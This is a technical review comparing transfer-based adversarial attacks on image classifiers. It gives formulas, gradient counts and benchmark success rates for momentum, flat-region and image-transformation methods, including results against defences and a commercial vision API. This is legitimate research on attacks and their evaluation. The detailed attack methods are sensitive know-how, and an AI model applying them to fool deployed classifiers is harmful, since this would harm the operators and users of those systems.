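Niu and colleagues, whose paper introduces gradient-guided sampling (GGS), tried to make better use of the samples. In plain averaging, each copy moves away from the current image in a random direction. In GGS, it moves in the direction that the previous copy's gradient indicates, by a random distance:

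$$\hat{x}_i = x_{t-1} + |p_i| \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1})$$

Here x_{t−1} is the current image, g_{i−1} is the gradient at the previous copy, and p_i is random noise of up to twice the perturbation budget. The copies are therefore shifted towards regions where the surrogate's loss is high. The attack then averages the gradients of all the copies and applies momentum as usual.

The paper gives enough detail to compare each attack's computation with its success. The table uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averages results over eight other models, three of them hardened against attacks. GRA averages gradients over nearby images and shrinks the updates to pixels whose update direction keeps flipping. PGN searches for regions where the loss is flat, and RAP computes each gradient after adding a perturbation chosen to weaken the attack.

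| Attack | Gradients per image | Images per second | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI (momentum) | 10 | 43.5 | 28.6% |
| VT | 210 | 4.7 | 48.1% |
| Plain averaging over noisy copies | 200 | – | 63.7% |
| GRA | about 200 | 4.7 | 70.5% |
| GGS | 200 | 4.9 | 79.9% |
| PGN | about 400 | 2.5 | 73.8% |
| RAP | about 2,800 | 0.25 | 46.1% |

Some of these gradient counts follow from the attacks' settings. Niu and colleagues list 20 samples per step for PGN, GRA and GGS, but PGN needs two gradients per sample because it estimates how the gradient changes. This is consistent with PGN running at about half the speed of GGS. RAP takes 400 steps and, after the first 100, computes eight extra gradients per step to find the disturbance. Its speed is not quite comparable with the others because it ran in smaller batches.

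Plain averaging beats VT here by 15.6 points while computing slightly fewer gradients. This supports the TA-Bench finding, although the two attacks may have used different amounts of noise. RAP computes over ten times as many gradients as VT but does slightly worse, so how an attack uses its gradients matters.

GGS beats momentum by 51.3 points, and plain averaging alone accounts for 35.1 of them, about two thirds. The other 16.2 points come from guiding the samples, which is good evidence that a method can get more from the same number of gradients than plain averaging does.

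The gain from guidance may be somewhat smaller than that. Niu and colleagues chose the noise range by testing GGS, and GRA and PGN both use wider ranges, so plain averaging might have done better with a range chosen for it. The comparison also covers only one surrogate.

Niu and colleagues also tried guiding each sample by the sum of all the earlier gradients in the same step. The success rate fell to 58.8%, lower than with plain averaging. The later gradients had become very similar to the average, so they added little new information, as with the correlated noise in the earlier example.

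### Do recent papers match the computation?

The GGS paper partly controls for the number of gradients computed. It compares GGS with VT, GRA and PGN using ten steps and 20 samples per step for every attack, though PGN has an advantage because it computes extra gradients. The paper also compares GGS with three momentum attacks that compute far fewer gradients, so GGS's lead over them includes the benefit of averaging.

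The paper's largest gains come from a less careful comparison. DI alone succeeded 45.5% of the time on the eight other models, while DI combined with GGS succeeded 89.1% of the time. GGS computes 20 gradients per step, whereas DI normally computes one. The paper doesn't report a result for DI averaged over 20 copies, which would be the matched baseline.

*Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) offers a different kind of improvement that can be added to an existing attack. It splits the gradient into a smooth part and a fine-detail part, steers the fine detail towards the background, and keeps the two parts from interfering with each other. This takes some filtering and one extra gradient per image, so each attack has nearly the same compute budget with or without Season.

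Season raised the success rates of eight attacks by an average of 6.6 points. TI and SI gained 15.5 and 16.0 points, and the other six gained an average of 3.6. Extra gradients can't explain these gains, but momentum may explain part of them. Season always uses momentum, but the paper says it follows Zhao and colleagues' settings, which leave momentum out of image-transformation attacks such as TI and SI.

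The gain also shrinks when the original attack is strong. Season raised the score of DI, the best of the eight, from 82.9% to 83.8%. In further tests with five surrogates and two perturbation budgets, it changed DI's score by between −0.6 and +1.3 points. Different original attacks may still compute different numbers of gradients, so one Season version can outperform another because it computes more of them.

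The TransferAttack benchmark doesn't equalise the number of gradients that attacks compute per step. Some of its highest scores belong to MEF (75.7%), which looks for flat regions, and to L2T (74.5%) and OPS (90.4%), which combine many image transformations. These scores are averages over the 12 models other than the surrogate. Wang and colleagues give each attack's detailed settings only in their code, so their tables don't show how many gradients these attacks computed.

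Whether a gain comes from computing more gradients hardly matters to someone defending a classifier, because PGN's 400 gradients take less than half a second per image and few attackers would mind the wait. If OPS succeeds 90.4% of the time, that rate is a fair measure of the threat in this test.

The scores are much weaker evidence about why an attack works. MEF's lead over momentum could come from its search for flat regions, the averaging that goes with it, or both. OPS is 16 points ahead of L2T, and extra copies alone may not explain that gap, since each additional copy helps less than the one before. Settling this would require running the attacks with the same number of gradient computations.

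### A test that would separate the two

Defenders of a new method can reasonably reply that a fair comparison must not only match computation but also consider whether the method uses its gradients better than plain averaging would. TA-Bench shows that results can differ greatly even when attacks compute the same number of gradients. Its strong back-end has an AAA of 42.42%, against 91.58% for I-FGSM, although both compute 100 gradients per image, one at each step.

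Plotting success against the total number of gradients per image can show how much of the gain comes from computing more of them. The plot should compare the new method with a plain average that uses the same image alterations and back-end, with the noise range and other settings of both tuned on separate images. The plain average should also be tested with different splits of its gradients between copies and steps, because the best split may differ between attacks. For example, 200 gradients could mean ten steps with 20 copies or 50 steps with four, and Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks can get worse after ten steps.

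If the new method's curve stays above the other at every budget and with several surrogates, the method provides a gain that averaging can't. If the curves meet at a high budget, the method only saves computation. That can still be useful, but most of these papers claim more. The GGS comparison provides one point on each curve, at 200 gradients and with one surrogate.

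## Did momentum and flat-region methods keep their advantage?

Momentum beat the plain iterative attack in TransferAttackEval, TA-Bench and the TransferAttack benchmark without computing extra gradients, at least under the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. Refinements of momentum gave a clear gain in one benchmark and none in another. Later attacks search for flat regions, where the loss is also high at neighbouring images. Some of these attacks have the best scores of any gradient-based attack, but they usually compute many more gradients.

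### Momentum and its two look-ahead versions

Write ∇L(z) for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at image z. Momentum (MI), Nesterov look-ahead (NI) and pre-gradient look-ahead (PI) share one update rule:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla L(z_t)}{\|\nabla L(z_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

They differ only in z_t, the point at which they compute the gradient:

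$$\text{MI: } z_t = x_t \qquad \text{NI: } z_t = x_t + \alpha\mu\, g_t \qquad \text{PI: } z_t = x_t + \alpha\nabla L(z_{t-1})$$

MI computes the gradient at the current image and divides it by the sum of its absolute values. Dong and colleagues added this division because the size of the gradient varies from step to step, and one large gradient could outweigh the rest. The attack then multiplies g, a running total of earlier gradients, by a decay factor μ, adds the new gradient, and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total. Setting μ to 0 gives I-FGSM, while setting it to 1 gives every earlier gradient full weight. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked at about 1.

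Here is an invented example for one pixel that starts at 120, with μ = 1 and steps of 2/255:

| Step | Gradient after division (arbitrary units) | Pixel under I-FGSM | Running total | Pixel under MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 122 | +5 | 122 |
| 2 | −2 | 120 | +3 | 124 |
| 3 | −1 | 118 | +2 | 126 |
| 4 | +1 | 120 | +3 | 128 |

I-FGSM ends where it began. MI keeps going up because the two small negative gradients don't outweigh the large positive one.

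NI first makes a trial move in the direction of the running total and computes the gradient there, but the real step still starts from x_t. The reasoning is that momentum will move the image that way anyway, so the attack should use the gradient at the point where the image is heading.

Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced PI in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021). They argued that the running total contains too many old gradients to guide the trial move well, so PI uses only the latest gradient. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, they reported success rates of 44.5% for MI, 51.9% for NI and 60.2% for PI. All three attacks compute one gradient per step, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

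Wang, Lin and colleagues developed PI as a step toward their main attack, EMI, which scored 72.7%. EMI averages the gradients at 11 points along the direction of the previous average gradient, so it computes 11 times as many gradients as PI. They also tried averaging over random points, which did considerably worse on ordinary victim models. But those points lay within one step of the image, at most 1.6/255 per pixel, whereas variance tuning uses noise of up to 24/255. A wider range might have made random averaging much stronger.

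### Two attacks called PI-FGSM

The PI-FGSM that Wang and colleagues test in the TransferAttack benchmark is the patch-wise attack, which is unrelated to pre-gradient PI and uses neither momentum nor a look-ahead. It averages 44.7%, against 38.3% for MI, but this difference is not evidence about pre-gradient look-ahead. The benchmark's results for gradient-based attacks include EMI, at 54.7%, but not pre-gradient PI.

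### A clear gain in ten steps

Zhao and colleagues found the same order that the original PI paper reported. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The budget is 16/255 except in the last column.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | DenseNet-121 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 53.9% |
| MI | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 67.2% |
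| NI | 87.2% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 31.1% | 67.8% |
| PI | 92.1% | 87.7% | 66.0% | 33.3% | 76.2% |

PI beats MI by 6 to 10 points on the three convolutional networks but by only 1.9 on the vision transformer. On an adversarially trained network, all four attacks score between 22.1% and 22.8%, about the same as the network's error rate without any attack.

Momentum may lead PGD partly because it makes larger changes to the image within the same budget. That doesn't explain PI's lead over MI, because PI's mean squared change at 16/255 was about a quarter smaller than MI's.

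These results depend on stopping the attacks early. Zhao and colleagues plotted success rate against the number of steps and found that all three momentum attacks level off within ten steps, after which further steps can reduce their success. The same pattern appeared with three other surrogates, and on the vision transformer and the hardened PubDef model.

Dong and colleagues reported that MI, unlike I-FGSM, keeps its high success rate as the number of steps grows. But they tested only one to ten steps, and MI's success rate can start to decline at about ten. Many later papers also stopped at ten steps, so their experiments couldn't have shown the decline.

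Zhao and colleagues also tested the argument behind PI directly. They varied how many past gradients guide the trial move, from one (PI) to 100 (in effect NI). Success fell as more gradients were used, and NI beat MI only in the early steps. This supports Wang, Lin and colleagues' claim that old gradients are a poor guide for looking ahead.

### No difference in TA-Bench

In TA-Bench, by contrast, PI, NI and MI score almost the same when combined with the benchmark's strong set of image transformations. Their AAAs are 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46% respectively. The largest gap, 0.04 points, is about 180 of the 450,000 predictions behind each score.

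One possible explanation is that the transformations already do what the look-ahead does. Suppose that the look-ahead alone fools a victim on five more images in a hundred, and that the transformations fool it on the same five and on forty others. Adding the look-ahead to the transformations would then gain nothing, even though it works when tested alone. Such overlap is plausible here because PI computes its gradient a short distance from the current image, and TA-Bench's transformations also shift the image, by adding random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel. If the look-ahead is about as long as one step, 1/255, the noise will usually shift the image further.

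However, TA-Bench's other results show that the look-ahead has no advantage even without any of the transformations. MI and PI both have an AAA of 87.64%, and NI has 87.79%, so the transformations aren't needed to explain the tie.

The number of steps is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues ran every attack in TA-Bench for 100 steps, far beyond the point where momentum attacks begin to overfit. The perturbation budget can't be the reason, since PI beat MI by nine points on DenseNet-121 at 8/255, the same budget as TA-Bench. The victim models may also contribute, because TA-Bench includes several transformers, and PI's lead was small on the one transformer that Zhao and colleagues tested.

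The length of the trial move could matter too. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant has no effect on MI, which uses only the sign of the running total, but it changes the length of NI's trial move. The published formula divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so each entry averages about 0.000004 in size and the trial move is negligible. Code that divides by the average absolute value instead gives entries of about 1 and a trial move of a useful length. PI has a similar problem because it uses the raw gradient, whose size depends on the surrogate and the image. Two implementations of NI or PI can therefore make trial moves of very different lengths.

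### Does momentum itself still help?

In TA-Bench, momentum alone lowers AAA from 91.58% to 87.64%. It also seems to help a little when added to the transformations. The ten best combinations all use some form of momentum, and the tenth has an AAA of 43.37%. The same transformations without momentum therefore can't have a lower AAA than that, so momentum must lower it by at least 0.9 points.

Momentum alone no longer helps when the budget limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. AAA is then 92.34% for MI and 92.31% for I-FGSM. Adding momentum to the transformations lowers AAA only from 56.09% to 55.76%, because it improves the attack from five of the ten surrogates and harms it from the other five. Momentum lowers average victim accuracy by 3.8 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and raises it by 4.3 points with the transformer Swin-B.

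Dong and colleagues suggested that momentum might transfer better partly because it makes the overall perturbation larger. The TA-Bench result fits that idea, since momentum's advantage disappears when both attacks have the same limit on overall perturbation size.

Their own experiments seem to contradict it, since momentum raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 44.7% to 81.4%. That test used six surrogates at once and limited the perturbation's overall size, and the step lengths added up to exactly the budget. An attack could use the whole budget only by moving in the same direction every time, so plain I-FGSM, which changes direction more often, must have ended with smaller perturbations. In TA-Bench, both attacks took 100 steps of length 1 under a budget of 5, so they could easily reach the limit. The two studies also used different models, so the difference in step lengths is a likely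 but unproven explanation for the conflicting results.

### Looking for flat regions

A newer group of attacks searches for images whose loss stays high when the image changes slightly. The surrogate and the victim have similar but not identical loss surfaces, so a high, narrow peak on one may be missing from the same place on the other.

A simple model shows the argument. Near a peak of height h, the loss at distance d is roughly

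$$L(d) \approx h - \tfrac{1}{2}k d^2$$

where k measures how sharply the peak curves. Suppose the victim has the same peaks as the surrogate, but shifted by a distance of 1. An attack that stops at the top of the surrogate's peak then reaches a loss of h − k/2 on the victim. A sharp peak with h = 10 and k = 8 gives 6, while a flatter one with h = 8 and k = 1 gives 7.5. The flatter peak is worse on the surrogate and better on the victim. Real loss surfaces differ by more than a shift, so the argument is a reason to try flat regions and doesn't guarantee that they transfer better.

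**RAP** (reverse adversarial perturbation) looks for an image that still works after the worst small disturbance n:

$$\max_{x'}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(f(x'+n), y)$$

Here x′ must stay within the perturbation budget, and ε_n limits the size of the disturbance. At each step, the attack first disturbs the image to lower the surrogate's loss as much as possible, which weakens the attack. It then computes the gradient at the disturbed image and uses it to update x′ itself. The disturbance easily lowers the loss on a narrow peak, so the updates favour broader peaks.

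**PGN** (penalizing gradient norm) subtracts a penalty from the loss, proportional to the length of the gradient, because a short gradient means that the loss changes slowly. Raising this new objective requires the matrix of second derivatives, H, which is far too large to compute for an image. PGN estimates its effect by comparing two gradients. Let u be the gradient scaled to length 1, λ the weight of the penalty and r a short distance. Then

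$$\nabla L(x) - \lambda H u \;\approx\; (1-\delta)\,\nabla L(x) + \delta\,\nabla L(x - r u), \qquad \delta = \lambda / r$$

The point x − ru lies slightly downhill from x, where the loss is lower. PGN draws random points around the current image, computes this pair of gradients for each, and averages the results before applying momentum. The penalty therefore becomes a weighted average of gradients, half of them taken at points downhill from the others.

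**MEF** (maximin expected flatness) samples points around the image, choosing them to approximate the neighbours where the attack is weakest, and updates the image to raise the loss there. To save computation, it chooses these points using gradients already computed for the main update.

**GRA** (gradient relevance attack) also averages gradients over nearby images but has no explicit measure of flatness.

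### The scores and what they cost

The table shows TransferAttack benchmark results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. VMI is momentum with variance tuning. The gradient counts come from the attacks' formulas and usual settings.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 1 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| AI-FGTM | 1 | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 1 | 39.9% | 34.9% |
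| IE-FGSM | 2 | 43.1% | 38.3% |
| GNP | 2 | 43.6% | 38.9% |
| VMI | 21 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| RAP | up to 9 | 53.6% | 49.8% |
| GRA | about 20 | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| PGN | about 40 | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| MEF | not stated | 77.5% | 75.7% |

Ten of the 21 attacks that the benchmark lists after VMI score below it. Wang and colleagues point to two of them, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which adapt the size of each step, as signs of unfair comparisons in earlier papers. But VMI computes about 21 times as many gradients as they do, so MI is the right baseline. AI-FGTM scores two points below MI, so its claimed advantage disappeared, while AdaMSI-FGM keeps a small lead of 1.6 points.

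Comparing GNP with IE-FGSM gives a rough test of whether a flatness penalty helps, since both compute two gradients per step. GNP uses the same kind of penalty as PGN but doesn't sample neighbours. IE-FGSM has no penalty and averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a point slightly further along. GNP leads IE-FGSM by only 0.6 points, too small a gap to mean much on 1,000 images. PGN scores 29 points more than GNP but uses about 20 times as many gradients, so much of its success may come from sampling neighbours rather than from the penalty.

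RAP's average is close to VMI's, but the two work best against different models. RAP fools VGG-16 87.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% for VMI. VMI leads 31.9% to 23.8% on the vision transformer ViT, and does much better against HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image. Searching for the worst neighbour, as RAP does, evidently isn't enough by itself to make an attack transfer well to every kind of model.

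GRA has better support, since it beat plain averaging by 6.8 points in Niu and colleagues' single-surrogate comparison at about 200 gradients per image. PGN beat plain averaging by 10.1 points in the same comparison, but it used twice as many gradients. A fair test of PGN would also give plain averaging 400 gradients per image.

The TransferAttack benchmark has no such test for MEF. MEF's lead over PGN also depends on the victim model. It is 18 points on ViT, but MEF scores slightly lower than PGN against three of the five defences.

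Neither TransferAttackEval nor TA-Bench includes RAP, PGN or MEF, so their results can't show whether searching for flat regions would still help an attack that already uses strong image transformations. The benefits could well overlap, because random noise and resizing also make the attack compute gradients at images near the current one.

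## Do newer image transformations beat the oldest ones?

DI, from 2019, beats the image transformations from the next two years when every attack averages the same number of copies. Attacks published since 2023 score far higher than DI, but they usually average many more copies. Simple shifting and stretching comes close to some of these newer attacks when it averages as many copies as they do.

### Four early transformations

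All of these attacks alter the picture before computing the gradient. With N copies per step, the gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(T_i(x)), y)$$

where each T_i is a transformation, usually a random one. The surrogate classifies the transformed copies, but g gives the effect of each pixel in the untransformed image x, and that is the image the attack updates. The copies serve only to compute the gradient.

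DI and TI move the object in the picture, while SI and Admix change pixel values without moving it. DI resizes the picture by a random amount and pads it with a border. Zhao and colleagues change the size by up to 10% and leave about three copies in ten unchanged. TI shifts the picture by a few pixels. SI darkens the picture by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor, such as 1/2 or 1/4. Admix adds a picture from another class at 20% strength, but the loss still uses the original label.

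### Two versions of TI

Write T_s for a shift by s pixels and w_s for the weight of that shift. An attack that really shifts the image computes

$$\sum_s w_s\, T_{-s}\big(\nabla L(T_s x)\big)$$

It shifts the image, computes the gradient, and shifts the gradient back so that it lines up with the original. This takes one gradient computation per shift. The original TI attack avoids the cost by assuming that the gradient hardly changes when the picture moves a little, so that ∇L(T_s x) ≈ ∇L(x). The sum then becomes

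$$\sum_s w_s\, T_{-s}\big(\nabla L(x)\big)$$

which is a single gradient blurred by a small filter. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +5, −1 and +4, and the filter weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The blurred gradient at the middle pixel is +1.75, so TI raises a pixel that I-FGSM would lower. The perturbation ends up with larger patches of the same sign.

Blurring can behave quite differently from shifting, so it is more than a substitute that takes less compute. If a classifier's loss didn't depend at all on the object's position, every shifted copy would give the original gradient. Shifting would then change nothing, but blurring would still smooth the perturbation.

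Zhao and colleagues shift the image by up to two pixels and Li and colleagues by up to three, while Wang and colleagues describe TI as blurring. In the TransferAttack benchmark, adding the blur to the momentum attack lowers the average success rate on seven ordinary models from 34.3% to 31.1% but raises it on five defences from 31.5% to 37.7%. The largest gain, from 13.3% to 32.3%, is against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Coarse patches probably survive this process better than pixel-sized ones. Because these results are for blurring, the lower rate on ordinary models is not evidence against shifting the image.

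### DI's lead at five copies each

Zhao and colleagues gave five copies each to five attacks, including VT, which adds random noise. The table shows the attacks' success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (no transformation) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
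| TI | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| VT | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| SI | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| Admix | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

DI scores highest on all four victims, though on ViT it leads VT by only one point. Its lead is clearer at a budget of 8/255, where it scores 91.6% on DenseNet-121 and the next best attack, TI, scores 85.6%. DI also has the smallest mean squared change of the five transformation attacks at that budget, so its lead doesn't come from altering the image more.

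VT beats TI on Inception-v3 and ViT in Zhao and colleagues' own results, although they also write that DI and TI consistently perform best. DI doesn't lead on every defended or commercial system either. Against DiffPure, VT scores 19.1% and DI 16.1%. On Google Cloud Vision, Admix scores 67%, SI 66% and DI 65%, which is too close to rank them.

### Does input diversity explain the ranking?

Many researchers believe that more varied copies of an image produce better transfer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each transformation changes the surrogate's raw score for its top class, averaged over 5,000 images and ten runs. DI had the highest value (0.23) and Admix the lowest (−0.035), while VT (0.000091), SI (0.00039) and TI (0.0017) were close to zero. DI was also the best attack and Admix the worst, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the difference in diversity.

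The measure is too crude to support that conclusion. It keeps the sign of each change, so a transformation that raised the score by 5 on half the images and lowered it by 5 on the rest would have a diversity of zero. Something like this may have happened with SI, which appears to change almost nothing even though it can darken an image to a tenth of its brightness. If the sign were ignored, Admix would rank second in diversity although it is the weakest attack. VT also has a lower value than SI but beats it on all four victim models in the table.

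The negative value for Admix may still be informative, because it means that blending in another picture tends to reduce the surrogate's score for its original answer, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a transformation should preserve the label. But a measure of diversity here should compare the gradients of different copies, because the attack averages them.

More variety in the transformed images can also make an attack less successful. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, propose PIA, an attack that moves the image's four corners at random, as if the camera had changed position. They tested different limits on this movement, expressed as a fraction of half the image's width and height. Average success over eight models, including the surrogate, rose from 76.2% at a limit of 0.1 to 82.9% at 0.6, then fell to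 78.1% at 0.9.

The kind of variety matters too. When Liang and colleagues tested transformations against a single vision transformer, perspective changes scored 49.3%, simpler stretching and slanting scored 41.3%, and elastic distortion, which can bend each part of the image differently, scored only 23.0%. The researchers suggest that perspective changes keep the gradient directions stable by preserving the object's geometric structure, and that unconstrained bending may disrupt those directions.

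### The opposite order in the TransferAttack benchmark

Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 56.6% for Admix, 49.6% for DI, 47.9% for SI and 38.8% for TI. Admix has the highest rate of the four here, although it ranked last in TransferAttackEval.

The most likely reason is the number of copies, which the benchmark doesn't equalise. If each attack keeps its original settings, Admix has an advantage over DI, which uses only one copy. The usual version of Admix may also gain from SI's rescaling, which Zhao and colleagues left out. TI's low score is less surprising because the benchmark describes the blurred version. Momentum probably isn't the cause, because Zhao and colleagues found much the same ranking after adding it.

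DEM, a 2020 attack in the same benchmark that averages DI over several resizing factors, helps separate these explanations. It scores 68.1%, 11.5 points above Admix, so resizing beats blending here too when a close relative of DI also uses several copies.

### TA-Bench's search for the best combination

Li and colleagues looked for the best combination of transformations instead of the best single one. Their search worked as follows:

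1. Start from the original image, as in I-FGSM, or from a random point within the budget, as in PGD.
2. Use no momentum, or one of MI, NI and PI.
3. Switch each of four alterations on or off: DI, TI, random noise (UN) and dropped patches (DP).
4. Add neither SI nor Admix, or SI alone, or Admix together with SI.
5. Run the combination from each of the ten surrogates against the other nine models, and calculate its AAA.

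These choices allow 384 combinations. Each uses a single altered copy per step, even with SI or Admix, so all of them compute the same number of gradients. DP divides the perturbation into patches and removes a random half of them at every step, so the attack can't depend on every patch being present.

UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM (DI² is another name for DI) came first, with an AAA of 42.42%. It also came first when the limit applied to the perturbation's overall size. Adding more transformations generally made the attack stronger.

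SI and Admix were exceptions. Adding SI to the winner worsened its AAA to 43.12% (43.28% in the paper's detailed results), and adding Admix worsened it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suggest that dropping patches while also rescaling or blending distorts the image so much that it no longer resembles the images the surrogate was trained on.

The results for individual surrogates make this explanation less general. The table shows average victim accuracy, so lower means a stronger attack.

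| Surrogate | Winning combination | With SI added |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.70% | 42.92% |
| ViT-B | 32.74% | 36.74% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 33.64% | 32.47% |
| Mixer-B | 46.60% | 44.30% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 52.98% | 44.00% |

SI weakens the attack with seven of the ten surrogates and strengthens it with the other three. The gain with EfficientNetV2-M is larger than the loss with ResNet-50, so the right amount of distortion seems to depend on the surrogate.

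Li and colleagues also kept every transformation at its default strength, because tuning each one in every combination would have taken too much computation. A gentler version of SI might have improved the winning combination. SI does help on its own, lowering the AAA of I-FGSM from 91.58% to 88.26%. The search therefore supports only the claim that SI and Admix, at their usual strength, add nothing on average to an attack that already uses the other four alterations.

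### Blocks, warps and learned combinations

Resizing or shifting applies the same change to the whole image. Many later attacks change different parts of the image differently, and some also combine many transformations.

- **SIA** splits the picture into blocks and applies a random transformation to each one, while preserving the overall layout.
- **BSR** shuffles the blocks and rotates them slightly.
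- **DeCoWA** warps the picture as if it were a rubber sheet, within limits meant to keep the object recognisable.
- **L2T** learns which combination of transformations to use at each step of the attack.
- **OPS** samples many transformations together with random noise and averages the gradients over both.

The table gives their scores in the TransferAttack benchmark beside those of the older attacks. The copy counts are the attacks' usual settings, mostly taken from Liang and colleagues, and the benchmark may have used different counts.

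| Attack | Usual copies per step | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI (blurred) | 1 | 38.8% | 33.9% |
| SI | several | 47.9% | 43.5% |
| DI | 1 | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| Admix | several | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| DEM | several | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| SIA | 20 | 71.1% | 68.8% |
| BSR | 20 | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| DeCoWA | not stated | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| L2T | up to 225 | 76.4% | 74.5% |
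| OPS | 200 | 91.2% | 90.4% |

DEM is a much stronger baseline than DI for the newer attacks. SIA leads DI by 23 points on the models other than the surrogate but leads DEM by only 3. Of the 15 image-transformation attacks the benchmark lists after DEM, seven score lower than DEM, and three of those also score lower than DI.

### Later attacks with equal copies

Liang and colleagues designed an experiment to study their own method, but it is also a useful test of the block-based attacks. They restricted PIA to simpler movements while keeping 20 copies per step. One version could only shift the image, by up to about 90 pixels in each direction. Another could also stretch it horizontally and vertically, so the attack closely resembles DI. The averages below cover seven victims, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

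| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 54.3% |
| Shifting only | 20 | 69.9% |
| Shifting and stretching | 20 | 71.7% |
| SIA | 20 | 72.6% |
| BSR | 20 | 73.8% |
| Full PIA | 20 | 80.5% |

SIA and BSR beat one-copy DI by 18 points or more, but they beat shifting and stretching by only 0.9 and 2.1 points, so most of their apparent advantage over DI doesn't require cutting the image into blocks. The simpler attack may succeed partly because it moves the image much more than DI and TI normally do. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because full PIA still averages 72.8% when each corner can move by only about 15 pixels.

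Full PIA beats shifting alone by 10.6 points with the same number of copies, so the choice of transformation matters. However, this evidence comes from the paper that introduces PIA, which used a range of movement chosen to suit the full attack. Shifting alone might have done better with a range chosen for it.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, also gave every attack the same number of copies, 21 per step, although the attacks normally use very different numbers. They argue that a comparison with unequal copies can't show whether a transformation is well designed. The table averages their results over the ten or eleven victims for each surrogate.

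| Surrogate | SIA | DeCoWA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.4% | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.2% | 80.4% | 84.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| ViT | 83.7% | 78.7% | 82.9% |

OPS beats SIA from three surrogates and loses from two, and its average lead over all five is less than half a point. On the seven ordinary victims in the TransferAttack benchmark, it leads SIA by 15.5 points. The two studies use different surrogates and mostly different victims, so copies may not explain the whole difference between the two leads. But the near tie gives little support to the idea that OPS transforms images better than SIA, rather than making good use of many copies.

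The ability to benefit from more copies could be valuable in itself. Liu and colleagues varied the number of copies from 10 to 101 and found that success generally rose, but some attacks gained much more than others. OPS samples from a large set of transformations and noise, so 21 copies may cover too little of it. A fair test would also run SIA with 200 copies to see whether it levels off before OPS does.

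The large gap between OPS and L2T in the TransferAttack benchmark also looks less certain. When Liang and colleagues ran OPS with 200 copies and L2T with up to 225, OPS led by only 2.7 points on the seven models other than the surrogate. Both attacks took more than six seconds per image, while SIA and BSR each took less than one second.

### What DI's victory covers

Zhao and colleagues write that DI outperforms all later attacks of its kind. Their experiments support this for TI, SI, VT and Admix, each tested alone on ordinary victim models with the same number of image copies as DI. The experiments don't show that DI with its usual single copy beats later attacks with their usual number of copies, and it did not beat VT in the earlier comparison.

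The newest of those four techniques dates from 2021. The comparison doesn't include SIA, BSR, DeCoWA, L2T or OPS, so their high scores don't contradict it. Liu and colleagues use equal numbers of copies for several newer attacks but leave out DI, and Liang and colleagues run DI only with its original settings. The closest substitutes for a many-copy DI are DEM and the version of PIA that only shifts and stretches. Both score 1 to 6 points lower than SIA and BSR. These block-based attacks therefore probably improve on DI, but by far less than their 23- and 26-point leads over it in the TransferAttack benchmark.

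## Do feature losses and altered backpropagation still help a stronger attack?

Feature attacks replace the loss on the surrogate's final label with a loss on an intermediate layer. Altered backpropagation keeps the usual loss but changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Most feature losses lose their advantage when the attack already uses good image transformations. Among the methods that alter backpropagation, SGM keeps its advantage across surrogates, and a few others help a great deal with particular surrogates.

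### How feature attacks work

Each layer of a network turns the image into a set of numbers called features. Early layers respond to colours and textures, and later ones to more complex patterns. Write f_l(x) for the features of image x at layer l. The general feature attack moves them as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{x'}\ d\big(f_l(x'),\, f_l(x)\big)$$

Here x′ must stay within the perturbation budget, and d is a distance such as the sum of squared differences. A network's middle-layer features tend to be less specific to that network than its final decision, so disrupting them should transfer better to other models. TAP applies this idea to all layers and also keeps the usual loss. AA moves the features towards those of an image from another class.

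**ILA** (intermediate level attack) improves an adversarial image that another attack has already made. It first runs an ordinary attack to get an image x₁, and records how the features changed, v = f_l(x₁) − f_l(x). It then looks for an image that moves the features further in the same direction, by maximising

$$v \cdot \big(f_l(x') - f_l(x)\big)$$

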